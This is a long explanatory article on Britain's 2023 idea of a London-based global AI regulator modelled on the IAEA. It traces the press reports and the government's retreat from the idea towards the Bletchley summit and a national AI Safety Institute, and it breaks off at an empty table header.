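# Britain's 2023 idea of a London-based global AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

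## The IAEA as a model, and British AI policy in spring 2023

In late May and June 2023 British newspapers reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was thinking of setting up a global watchdog for artificial intelligence in London. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The Times reported on 3 June that the plan was one of several ideas the prime minister's office was considering, according to *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), a summary by the Indian news agency PTI. But on 4 July Sunak told MPs that an IAEA equivalent for AI was "long into the distance", according to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023). On 2 November he closed an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park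 by claiming that its agreements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity", as Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. By then Britain had a national institute for testing AI models and, from the summit, plans for an international scientific report, but no global regulator. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), a commentary from the London foreign-policy think tank Chatham House, described the new institute as "a long way from a global governance model".

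### The agency in Vienna

The IAEA began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved the agency's founding Statute in October 1956. According to the IAEA's own history, the agency was created on 29 July 1957, when the United States ratified the Statute. That October, its first General Conference chose Vienna as its seat. In December 2025 it had 181 member states, a 35-country Board of Governors and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Timor-Leste won approval as the 182nd member in September 2026, according to 央视新闻's *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. The United States, Russia and China are all members.

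Article II of the IAEA Statute requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that nothing it supplies or supervises serves a military purpose. Four of the Statute's seven functions promote atomic energy by helping with research, supplies of material and equipment, technical information, and the training of scientists. Another covers safety standards, and another covers safeguards, the system of declarations, accounting and inspections for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

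States come under safeguards by consent. Under its Statute, the agency applies safeguards to whatever it has provided, to arrangements between countries if the parties request it, and to a state's own nuclear activities if that state requests it. CNN notes that most agreements in force are with countries that have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, a promise the agency verifies under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the agency finds a problem, it can cut off assistance and take the matter to the UN Security Council, but it has no force of its own. In 1994 the agency's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and suspended most technical cooperation, and North Korea left the agency.

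All of this work takes place between states. Only states can join, each has one vote in the General Conference, and the agency must respect "the sovereign rights of States" under its Statute. An electricity company that wants to build a reactor applies to its national regulator for a licence, which the IAEA can neither grant nor refuse. The agency's safety standards apply directly only to its own operations and to projects it assists. Other plants are covered when a government requests it.

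Private companies developed the most capable AI models in 2023, but an agency modelled on the IAEA would check what governments were doing, or perhaps what governments were doing about their companies. A body that wrote rules for the companies and punished breaches would be closer to an international version of a domestic nuclear regulator. "Watchdog" can describe either kind of body, but "regulator" really only fits the second.

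### Why AI executives and politicians reached for it

A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 put the comparison before a large audience. The main witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In Tech Policy Press' transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, the subject first comes up with another witness, Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry who had argued in The Economist for an international AI agency. Senator Dick Durbin asked Marcus how such a body would ever get authority over everyone involved. Durbin did not think the nuclear cases helped, since government had been in that field "from day one", whereas AI was an innovation without boundaries. Marcus replied that this was probably above his pay grade. Altman then granted that the idea sounded naive, but said, "There is precedent. We've done it before with the IAEA."

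Altman thought it workable because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips, the supply chain for those chips is narrow, and the United States has power over the companies in it. This is the best part of the analogy. Making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can count both. If training a frontier model requires a great many chips, perhaps inspectors could count those too. (Frontier AI was the British government's later term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) The argument answers Durbin less well, because the leverage Altman described belonged to Washington, and he spoke of the United States setting standards that other countries would then have to join. An agency based elsewhere would have to rely on the United States for that leverage.

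Altman was also less attached to the IAEA than the quotation suggests. Later in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham brought up the commission that licenses American nuclear power plants and asked whether AI needed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman agreed that it did. When Graham turned to China, Altman said the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some set of controls had global effect. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency.

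The agency's history probably helped too. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls it "an incredible feat" that the agency was negotiated in only four years while the world was split between hostile blocs. Washington and Moscow both joined in 1957, which offered a precedent to anyone who feared that rivalry between Washington and Beijing would rule out any agreement on AI. The MP Greg Clark used this precedent when he questioned Sunak on 4 July, asking whether the planned summit was for like-minded countries or for everyone, like the IAEA, which includes China and Russia.

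### OpenAI's proposal of 22 May

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI put the idea in writing in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about future systems far more capable than any then existing. Altman signed it with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields, and they offered three ideas for managing this. The leading developers should coordinate, either inside a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. Researchers needed to find out how to make a superintelligence safe. The world would also "eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts".

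The international agency would oversee any development effort above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help identify these efforts. The three also suggested that companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and that individual countries could then put it into law.

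Systems below the threshold would not need licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of "today's systems" comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have regulated anything the company was then selling. The agency would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, while the post left questions such as what an AI may say to each country.

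The body proposed in OpenAI's post would be more powerful than the real IAEA. The IAEA carries out comparable inspections and audits, but it has no equivalent of the power to restrict deployment, since it does not tell a country how many reactors it may run. The post leaves out the promotional half of the IAEA's work, the help with research and materials that gave poorer countries a reason to join, and offers nothing in particular to a government with no frontier developer of its own. It also puts no number on the threshold and does not say who would belong to the authority, where it would sit, or what would happen to a company or state that turned the inspectors away. These omissions are reasonable in a post that its three signatories called "initial thinking", but anyone who took up the idea would have had to design nearly all of it.

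Altman's emphasis has since changed. When he next appeared before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow America's AI efforts (Fortune, 2025).

### Britain's starting point

In spring 2023 the British government did not want even a domestic AI regulator. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, its white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ruled out any new regulatory body and, for the time being, new AI legislation, in contrast to the European Union. Existing authorities in fields such as health and safety, competition and human rights would apply five common principles to the AI they encountered. Some in the industry were disappointed, according to Silicon UK's *PM: UK Can Be 'Home Of Global AI Safety Regulation'* (2023).

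The government's stated policy abroad was also to use existing institutions. On 22 May, the day of OpenAI's post, the junior technology minister Paul Scully answered a Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023). He listed the forums where Britain was working on AI: the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the international standards bodies. He did not propose a new one or mention a London authority, which The Times reported two weeks later. He also warned the MP who had called the debate not to assume that the government saw no need for legislation, so the domestic position was perhaps softening.

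On 24 April the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The press release, UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), compares the taskforce to the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The new taskforce was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Safety was part of its job from the beginning, but the money was for model infrastructure and public-service procurement, and the first pilots were to be in public services. Most of the release is about growth, productivity and "sovereign" national capability, so it reads as industrial policy with a safety element. By July Sunak was telling the Liaison Committee that the taskforce's early funding was specifically for safety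 research.

### The last week of May

On 24 May, between those two descriptions of the taskforce, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Their joint statement that day, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". They also discussed voluntary safety measures and "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". Sunak said that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The three executives agreed to work with the taskforce, whose safety work was now to "inform international approaches". The statement does not mention an agency, in London or elsewhere.

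*Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025), a Time magazine feature, later gave a fuller account from unnamed sources. It describes a polite conversation about economic opportunity until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that Sunak wanted to know why the executives had signed a declaration that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Perrigo also writes that Sunak got each executive to promise the government access to new models before release. The joint statement goes no further than voluntary actions that the companies were "considering".

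The dates in this account do not quite fit. The only well-known declaration of that kind appeared on 30 May, six days after the meeting. It already had hundreds of signatures, so its organisers must have been collecting them for some time, and Sunak may have heard about it early. Alternatively, the sources, speaking well over a year later, may have combined two separate memories.

The declaration, *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long and calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it and explained in a preamble that the short text was meant to "open up discussion". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at release. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the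 world, and professors from several Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The sentence doesn't recommend any institution, and someone who thinks an AI version of the IAEA is hopeless could still sign it. The nuclear parallel is much stronger in the material published with it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. The release also cites J. Robert Oppenheimer's call for international coordination after the atomic bomb. A politician who read it that week could easily have thought of the IAEA, since OpenAI's post was only eight days old.

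It is harder to establish whether Sunak got the idea that way. *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*, a press article from the days that followed, reported both that Altman had been promoting an IAEA-style watchdog and that he had met Sunak the week before. Both are true, but it is an inference from the timing that Altman argued for such a body at the Downing Street meeting, or that the London plan came from him.

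## What was reported in May and June 2023, and how firm it was

On 22 May, the day OpenAI published its post, Darren Jones, the Labour MP for Bristol North West, told the House of Commons that OpenAI wanted a new intergovernmental organisation to oversee high-risk AI. "Would it not be great if that organisation was based in Britain?" he asked, according to Hansard. Jones was speaking in a short evening debate on AI, which he had called and the minister Paul Scully answered.

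Jones's main interest was testing. At the end of April he had written to the government asking Britain to bring countries together to test the most advanced models safely. He had in mind Canada, the United States and, as far as possible, China, because the leading companies were there. He doubted that forums such as the G7 and the OECD could build the shared facilities needed or monitor the companies. Scully agreed that Britain should be "at the forefront of the solutions he talked about", but he went through the organisations Britain already belonged to and did not say whether it should host a new one.

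There is no sign that Jones's question led to the plan The Times reported twelve days later. He was an opposition MP, and anyone in British politics who read OpenAI's post could have had the same idea. The idea came up again in June 2025, when the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins called for an AI safety agency modelled on the IAEA and based in Britain. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the exchange.

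### A doubt in the Guardian, a plan in The Times

On 31 May the Guardian reported that government sources considered a new international organisation for AI unrealistic. The government's public position that day was much the same. In the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) called it "imperative" to work closely with partners so that national rules would fit together and the global market would not fragment. He had taken the same position in the debate with Jones.

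The Times gave a different impression three days later, on 3 June. According to PTI's summary of its report, which The Week and NDTV carried in India, a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, was "among the ideas under consideration" in Downing Street. Sunak would discuss how to cooperate on monitoring AI when he met President Biden the following week. The plans were at an early stage, but if Sunak went ahead, the government could try to recruit quickly to get the authority running.

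PTI's summary quotes two of the newspaper's sources without naming them. A minister called Britain "the best place" for such an organisation because so many of the big AI firms were already well established there. This is an argument for putting an agency in Britain if one is created. A government source said the prime minister was "very alive to the need for international alignment" as the technology developed, which Scully had more or less said on the record. Neither quotation mentions the IAEA, inspections or a regulator, so the most striking part of the story depends on the newspaper's own account of what Downing Street was considering.

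That account may well have been accurate without contradicting the Guardian's, since advisers in the prime minister's office can consider an idea that officials elsewhere think hopeless. Sunak may have become more interested between the two reports, although there is no evidence of this. Doubts about a new international body were in print before most people had heard that London might host one.

The description of the body also changes within a few paragraphs of PTI's summary. It is first a "watchdog" to oversee threats, then an "authority", and then, in the passage on the European Union's plans, a "regulator". A reader could not have told from these terms whether the body would have any power over a company.

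### Four different bodies

By Wednesday 7 June, when Sunak was in Washington, several outlets were reporting some version of the plan as his aim. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) said he had "hopes of establishing a global watchdog in London". ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* said the hopes were for "a global regulator based in Britain, and a CERN style research centre". The French news agency AFP put out two reports. One, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US* (2023), said Sunak was "pitching for" a future global regulator in London. The other, *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023), said Britain "looks also to host a future world regulator".

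None of the four reports attributes the claim to anyone, named or unnamed. Sunak's quotes in all four are about leadership, companies, investment and research. The reporters may have heard about the plan from officials travelling with the prime minister or taken it from The Times. The research centre ITV reported does not appear in PTI's summary of the Times report, which suggests ITV had at least one other source.

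Some of this coverage was also imprecise. Bloomberg reported that Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford had told TalkTV that within two years AI could help to create bioweapons or cyberattacks that could "kill many humans". AFP reported that an unnamed adviser, presumably Clifford, had warned that AI "could wipe out humanity within two years". Coverage that exaggerated the warning this much within a couple of days could probably have exaggerated a tentative plan too.

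Taken together, the reports describe at least four possible bodies, and a government could set up any one of them without the others.

ITV and AFP used the word "regulator". A global regulator would need legal authority over companies outside Britain, and no report explains where that authority would come from.

A monitoring agency, which is closer to the IAEA, fits Bloomberg's "watchdog" and the cooperation on monitoring that Sunak was expected to discuss with Biden. Diana Villiers Negroponte, a scholar at a Washington think tank, also described such an agency in *Sunak Meets with Biden*, the Wilson Center's preview of the visit. She wrote that Sunak would propose a "grand plan" of a summit, a global watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body. She gave no source for this, and she expected the proposals to get a warm reception.

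The model for the research body was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where European governments pool their money to build particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. It does research and has no inspection role. A CERN for AI would presumably buy computing power and hire scientists to study advanced models in the public interest. Reports differed on how it would relate to CERN itself. ITV described a research centre in CERN's style, while Negroponte described a body "under the auspices of CERN", which would mean asking CERN to take on a new subject.

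The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague tried to connect the laboratory to the regulator in a report that same month. According to *What's the issue?* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, they recommended an AI laboratory modelled on CERN to do safety research and testing. In time it would serve as the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. Their proposal at least set out a sequence, in which Britain would build the technical expertise and a regulator could then draw on it. But Blair and Hague held no government office, and their report was highly critical of the government's approach to AI.

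The remaining possibility, a hub for coordinating national rules, would not need a new agency. Sanchez-Graells (2023), a law professor at Bristol, interpreted the Washington visit this way in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*. He described Sunak as pitching Britain as "the ideal hub for AI regulation", with a model less "draconian" than the EU's and stricter than anything in the United States. Other governments would then copy British rules or align their own with them. Sanchez-Graells thought the case was weak. He wrote that the white paper of March 2023 could "hardly be considered stringent at all", and that even the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the British regulators that would have to apply it, had pointed out its shortcomings.

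The hub is the only one of the four that a named minister described as work in progress. Asked whether the government planned to promote its regulatory model to other governments, Viscount Camrose, a junior technology minister, replied in a written answer of 19 June that it was already doing so in bilateral meetings and international forums (Camrose 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He gave the example of a presentation of the white paper to an OECD working party in Paris. These activities were ordinary diplomacy and fell far short of setting up an inspectorate in London.

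Commentary soon dropped the qualifications. On 9 June the Telegraph columnist Andrew Orlowski wrote in UnHerd (2023) that the prime minister's office was seeking to found "a nuclear-style global AI watchdog based in London", and that Sunak needed Biden's blessing for it. Six days earlier the watchdog had been reported as one of several ideas at an early stage. Orlowski had no reason to play the plan down, because he opposed it and thought Britain was turning from a pioneer of computing into a "bureaucratic overlord".

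### What Sunak asked for in Washington

Downing Street announced a summit for Sunak's visit to Washington. The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised a meeting in the autumn where countries, companies and researchers would agree "safety measures to evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks. The summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. In Washington, Sunak would stress the importance of allies and companies working on "an international framework" for safe AI. The release quotes supportive comments from Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and executives at Microsoft, Palantir and the British firm Faculty. Nothing in the release, including these comments, mentions an agency.

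Like "framework", some of what Sunak told reporters could cover an agency. When one asked why anyone should listen to a "mid-size country" on AI regulation, Sunak answered that Britain was the only country apart from the United States to have brought together the three leading companies working on large language models, and that it was "the natural place to lead the conversation", according to ITV News. He also told broadcasters that Britain was in a good position to lead work on a "global architecture for regulation", according to the Press Association story *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (Alliance News, 2023). This second remark was the closest he came during the visit to publicly proposing an institution, though such an architecture might be a set of agreements between national governments rather than a system with an agency at its centre.

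Sunak and Biden met at the White House on 8 June and then took questions together. According to the transcript, Biden (2023), *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Sunak announced that the two had "agreed to work together on AI safety, including multilaterally" and said that Britain looked forward to hosting the summit. He also said that Britain, having left the EU, was free to regulate technologies like AI "more quickly and flexibly", a claim about domestic law.

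Laura Barrón-López of PBS then asked Sunak how regulating AI would differ from the world's response so far to climate change, which she called another existential threat. Proposing an international inspectorate would have been a direct answer, since the climate negotiations have never produced one with real powers over governments. Sunak instead spoke about "guardrails" that he and Biden wanted to discuss with other countries, and about measures they could take cooperatively. He cited the UN's annual climate conferences, known as COP, as an example of the spirit needed on AI.

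Biden gave his answer on AI a little later, when the BBC asked him about trade. He said the developers he had met were themselves worried about the technology getting out of hand. "We're looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall," he said, describing the effort as putting together a proposal and "a group of nations" to work out how to deal with AI. He wanted watermarks on everything AI produced. He added that the United States had no greater faith in any other country's ability to find a way through this.

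Biden's endorsement was generous, and more than Sunak's critics had expected him to get, but it was for the autumn summit. Neither leader mentioned a new agency, a global regulator, the IAEA or CERN in the press conference, though Sunak may have raised one of them in private.

*The Atlantic Declaration*, the joint text that the two governments released that day, covers trade, technology, energy and defence, and deals with AI in two short passages. Both countries would speed up their cooperation on AI, focusing on safe and responsible development. They welcomed the work under way at the OECD, the UN, the Council of Europe, the G7 and other existing bodies, and recognised "the need to go further". The United States welcomed the summit and committed to attend "at a high level". The summit's tasks would include exploring "safety measures to evaluate and monitor risks from AI".

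"The need to go further" could mean almost anything. Elsewhere, the declaration sets up a council of investors in strategic technologies, due within twelve months, and a joint standing committee on nuclear energy cooperation. It also provides for senior officials from the White House and Downing Street to meet twice a year to keep the plan moving. If the two governments had agreed even to study an AI agency, they could easily have added a line about it. The omission means that Sunak came home without public American support for an agency, though it does not prove that he never asked, since a declaration between two countries is an odd place to found a global institution.

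### "The geographical home"

Four days later, on 12 June, Sunak gave the idea its strongest public support in a speech opening London Tech Week, an annual industry event. The speech was mostly about making Britain the best country in the world for technology businesses, but he also said the country should be both the intellectual home and "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*).

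The Press Association had the line in advance from extracts released by Downing Street, and reported early that morning that Sunak was positioning Britain "as a potential home of a global regulator". This was a reasonable reading, because a country can become an intellectual home by publishing and presenting white papers, but "geographical" suggests an organisation based there. After nine days of stories about a London watchdog, Downing Street must have known how reporters would take the word. A conversation with a press officer, or just the previous week's coverage, may also have influenced the agency's wording.

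Sunak's sentence commits him to very little. It expresses a wish for "regulation" rather than "a regulator". A treaty organisation in London would fulfil that wish, but so would a permanent office for future summits or a British testing team whose results other governments used. Sunak gave no date, cost or list of members, and he did not say whom the regulation would bind.

Sunak set out his approach to AI safety under three headings: research at home, cooperation abroad, and the use of AI to improve people's lives. The "geographical home" line ends the section on cooperation abroad, straight after the summit, which he again compared to COP. He had now made that comparison twice in five days, to two very different audiences, and had not once made a comparison with the IAEA. COP is a recurring conference where governments negotiate, whereas the IAEA has a permanent staff who carry out inspections.

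None of the firm commitments in the speech concerned a global regulator. The £100 million was for the existing taskforce, and Sunak now presented it as more funding for AI safety than any other government was giving. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, to help build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An inspectorate would need such access, but the companies were offering it voluntarily and to one national government. The UK government's announcement of the speech, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), put the pledge to technology businesses first and mentioned AI in connection with the autumn summit.

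### No document, budget or named minister

No official document proposed a global AI regulator in May or June 2023, the government published no budget or draft statute for one, and no minister backed the idea on the record. The government's main public texts on AI in those weeks were the joint statement with the three chief executives, the announcement of the summit, the Atlantic Declaration and the London Tech Week speech, and none of them proposes such a body. The one minister who supported London as the location did so anonymously. Ministers speaking on the record talked about other things, even when an MP raised the subject. After the Washington visit, Luke Evans, the MP for Bosworth, asked what the Foreign Office was doing to bring the world together around "a globally agreed framework on AI". According to Evans's website, the Foreign Office minister Anne-Marie Trevelyan replied that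 the government was planning a summit to agree safety measures.

Some of these gaps prove little. The IAEA's founders took four years to get from a speech to a working agency, so the lack of a draft statute is unsurprising for an idea that had been in the newspapers for ten days. Officials may also have written internal papers that were never released. Sunak's silence in Washington is better evidence. The regulator would have needed American support more than any other country's, yet he didn't mention the idea when he took a question about global AI regulation beside the American president.

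The summit was a firmer plan than the regulator. Within a week of the Times report, the summit had an official announcement, a host, a season and a written American promise to attend, while the regulator had only a few unattributed sentences in the press and one suggestive phrase in a speech. Most likely people in Downing Street did discuss a London agency seriously, and Sunak liked the idea enough to let the stories run and to hint at it on 12 June. His advisers may have floated it to see how other governments would react, as advisers often do, but that is a guess. The agency was never government policy, and Sunak was soon playing down even the summit. *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation* (Hayward, 2023), in the New Statesman, reported that he told MPs on 4 July the summit was "about just bringing people together".

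## How the government backed away, July to November 2023

Sunak told the Liaison Committee on 4 July that "we are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI", according to the House of Commons transcript. Nobody at the hearing asked whether he still wanted an AI agency in London. Greg Clark, who also chaired the Commons science committee, had asked whom Sunak would invite to the summit, and mentioned the IAEA only as an example of a body that includes China and Russia. Sunak replied that he hoped to bring together people who were "thinking about these things in a similar way", then volunteered the remark about an IAEA equivalent.

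Sunak's use of "anyone" was odd, because a month earlier newspapers had reported the plan as his own, though he had never publicly proposed it. He accepted that "ultimately there will need to be some co-ordination" between countries, and called his plans for the summit "quite early thinking". He did not say that Britain had considered the idea of an agency and dropped it, or that the idea was bad. He postponed it, and in the meantime offered a meeting where countries could "exchange ideas and share information".

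The Independent's *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says* presented Sunak's answer as meaning that the world was still far from an alliance that included China and Russia. The transcript doesn't quite support that, because Sunak was talking about any AI equivalent of the IAEA, whoever joined it. Readers of the article could have concluded instead that a Western agency might still be close.

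Clark then asked whether the King's Speech in November, which sets out the government's planned legislation, would include an AI Bill. Sunak would not say, but he thought the government could do "lots of this without legislation". His examples included watermarking, sharing information before a model's release, openness about training data, and "the reporting and licensing of large training runs". Licensing is a regulator's job, and a government would probably need a law to refuse a company a licence. Sunak did not explain how this would work without one, and he left licensing out of his main speech on AI in October.

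When Clark objected that the companies were calling for legislation, Sunak answered that they wanted guard rails. He said the first stages might "just require us to get in there" and evaluate the models. The three leading companies had promised the necessary access in June. Sunak thus kept one part of a watchdog's work, the examination of models, but it depended on the companies' goodwill. A company that withdrew its models from British testers would have broken a promise, but not a legal agreement of the kind that may bind a state to admit IAEA inspectors.

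### A smoke alarm and an "international offer"

On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit, listed in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). They were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, measures that individual organisations should take, areas for joint research, and ways to show what safe AI could do for the world. The list did not include a new international body. The collaboration process came closest, but its purpose was to work out how best to support "national and international frameworks". The summit was to build on work at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

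In the same statement, dated 19 September, the government also announced that the technology department had set up a central function to "identify, measure and monitor" AI risks. Sunak had reportedly wanted to discuss monitoring with Biden in June, when the press was calling the proposed body a watchdog, but now a team of British civil servants was doing it. Matt Clifford became vice-chair of the taskforce, which had just been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. He was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, and the government wanted him to link the taskforce's work with the summit's.

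Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said in September that she hoped for an agreement on a "smoke alarm" for AI risks, a phrase that could describe an international monitoring system. In the Commons on 9 November, in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she equated it with "responsible capability scaling" by developers. Under that approach, each company monitors its own AI and decides in advance which signs of dangerous capability will make it add safeguards or stop.

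On 22 September, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, spoke to the UN General Assembly, mostly about AI. "Global regulation is falling behind current advances," he said (Dowden, 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*). He thought the problem called for "a new form of multilateralism" and for meetings more often than once a year. The speech was a good occasion to propose an agency, since Eisenhower had launched the idea of the IAEA at the General Assembly seventy years earlier. But the only institution Dowden offered was the British taskforce, which he hoped would become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer".

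Dowden did not define the "international offer". It could have meant that other governments would help run the taskforce, or that Britain would do some testing for them. The Associated Press, in a report in Newsday (2023), took it to mean expertise that Britain could offer other countries, which fits the rest of the speech better. Dowden said that only nation states could reassure the public about the gravest national security concerns, and that it was important to build the capacity to test models "in liberal, democratic countries". He seems to have had several national bodies in mind, starting with Britain's. He also admitted that governments might not yet know "even the fora" in which they would have to settle these matters.

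### Clifford's denial and the draft agenda

Clifford made the clearest break with the June reports. On 3 October he posted on social media that the summit's focus on international collaboration did not mean setting up "a single new international institution". He expected most countries to want their own capabilities.

Sunak's answer in July had been about timing, but Clifford's reason might still hold in ten years: if every important government can test models for itself, an international tester has much less to do. The United States may already have been proving him right. After Washington announced its own institute on the first day of the summit, a British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had informed Britain of their plan months before (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023). The official was trying to dispel talk of a snub, so the claim should be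 treated with some caution. If it is true, people in the British government probably knew when Clifford posted that their most important partner would not be relying on an institution in London.

Questions remained after his denial because the Guardian had seen a draft agenda for the summit that referred to an "AI Safety Institute". According to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, the institute was meant to ensure that national security agencies could properly evaluate frontier models. Under the draft, the summit would end with "like-minded" countries discussing how those agencies could scrutinise AI. Meanwhile, Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate a joint statement on risks, and were promoting the taskforce for a global role.

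Other press reports that month suggested that several governments would share the institute. *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit* (Alvarez Pineiro, 2023) reported on 11 October that Britain would propose a body to help governments evaluate the national security risks of frontier AI. It would encourage cooperation with other countries and grow out of the taskforce, which was then negotiating with Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. No official said publicly who would own such an institute or appoint its director.

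The draft agenda and Clifford's post are consistent if the institute was always going to be British, with other governments using its results, which is roughly what Sunak announced two weeks later. Some officials may have hoped for joint ownership and failed to find partners, but none of them has said so. In either case, by October even the most ambitious version reported in the press had no power to make rules and was meant mostly for allied countries.

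The draft of the summit's joint statement, dated 16 October, described the nature of the problem. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) quoted its warning of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the most dangerous capabilities, along with a passage on the benefits for health, education and science. Officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October. Around then, Donelan told a technology conference that the summit might be repeated "every year or every six months", City AM's *AI summit could happen twice a year* reported.

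Clifford explained his thinking at more length just before the summit, in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, published by PoliticsHome. Private companies, he wrote, had dominated AI more than they had any other strategically important technology of the past two centuries, and governments lacked the skills to check their claims. He thought the taskforce was a good start, but that now "we need to build international public sector capacity". He did not propose a single organisation to hold that capacity, and hoped only that the summit would "begin a conversation".

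### Sunak's speech of 26 October

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered six days before the summit opened, Sunak (2023) said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He called this "a point of principle" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". In June he had wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. He now announced instead an AI Safety Institute "right here in the UK", which would test new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks.

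Sunak gave two reasons for having a public body do this work. Only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He also said, much as Dowden had at the UN, that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". The first reason supports any independent tester, including an international one, but the second, if he meant it literally, is an argument against ever giving the job to an international agency. A practical reason to keep the work national is that testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may depend on secret knowledge that governments would not want to give an international staff.

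Three parts of the plan were still international. Sunak would push for a first international statement on the nature of the risks. He would also propose a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a report on the state of AI science. He took inspiration for the panel from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments and has no regulatory power. Finally, Britain would make its institute's work "available to the world".

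Computing's *Rishi Sunak announces AI Safety Institute, outlines vision for global initiatives* reported that only a select group of governments would see the more sensitive national security findings. In the speech, Sunak still set out an "ultimate goal" of a more international approach, in which partners would work together to make sure that AI systems were safe before release, but he attached no date or organisation to it.

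Ministers went on describing the national institute in global terms. In a speech published by the UK Government, Donelan said on 30 October that the government wanted "to take the work of our Taskforce to the world". When Sunak launched the institute at the end of the summit, he called it "a global hub on AI safety", according to the UK Government's press release. The phrase replaced June's "geographical home" and suggested a central place for Britain without requiring any other country to join. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter sent to a House of Lords committee the same day, more plainly described the taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure".

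The summit's documents divided the work along national lines. In a statement on safety testing published by the UK Government, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models "developed within their countries". They would do this under their own laws and work with other governments that had "aligned interests". The scientific report was a more collective project. According to the UK Government (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

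The table follows five functions of a possible watchdog from the June reports to the end of the summit.

| Function | Press reports, June | Sunak, 4 July | September to mid-October | 26 October to 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
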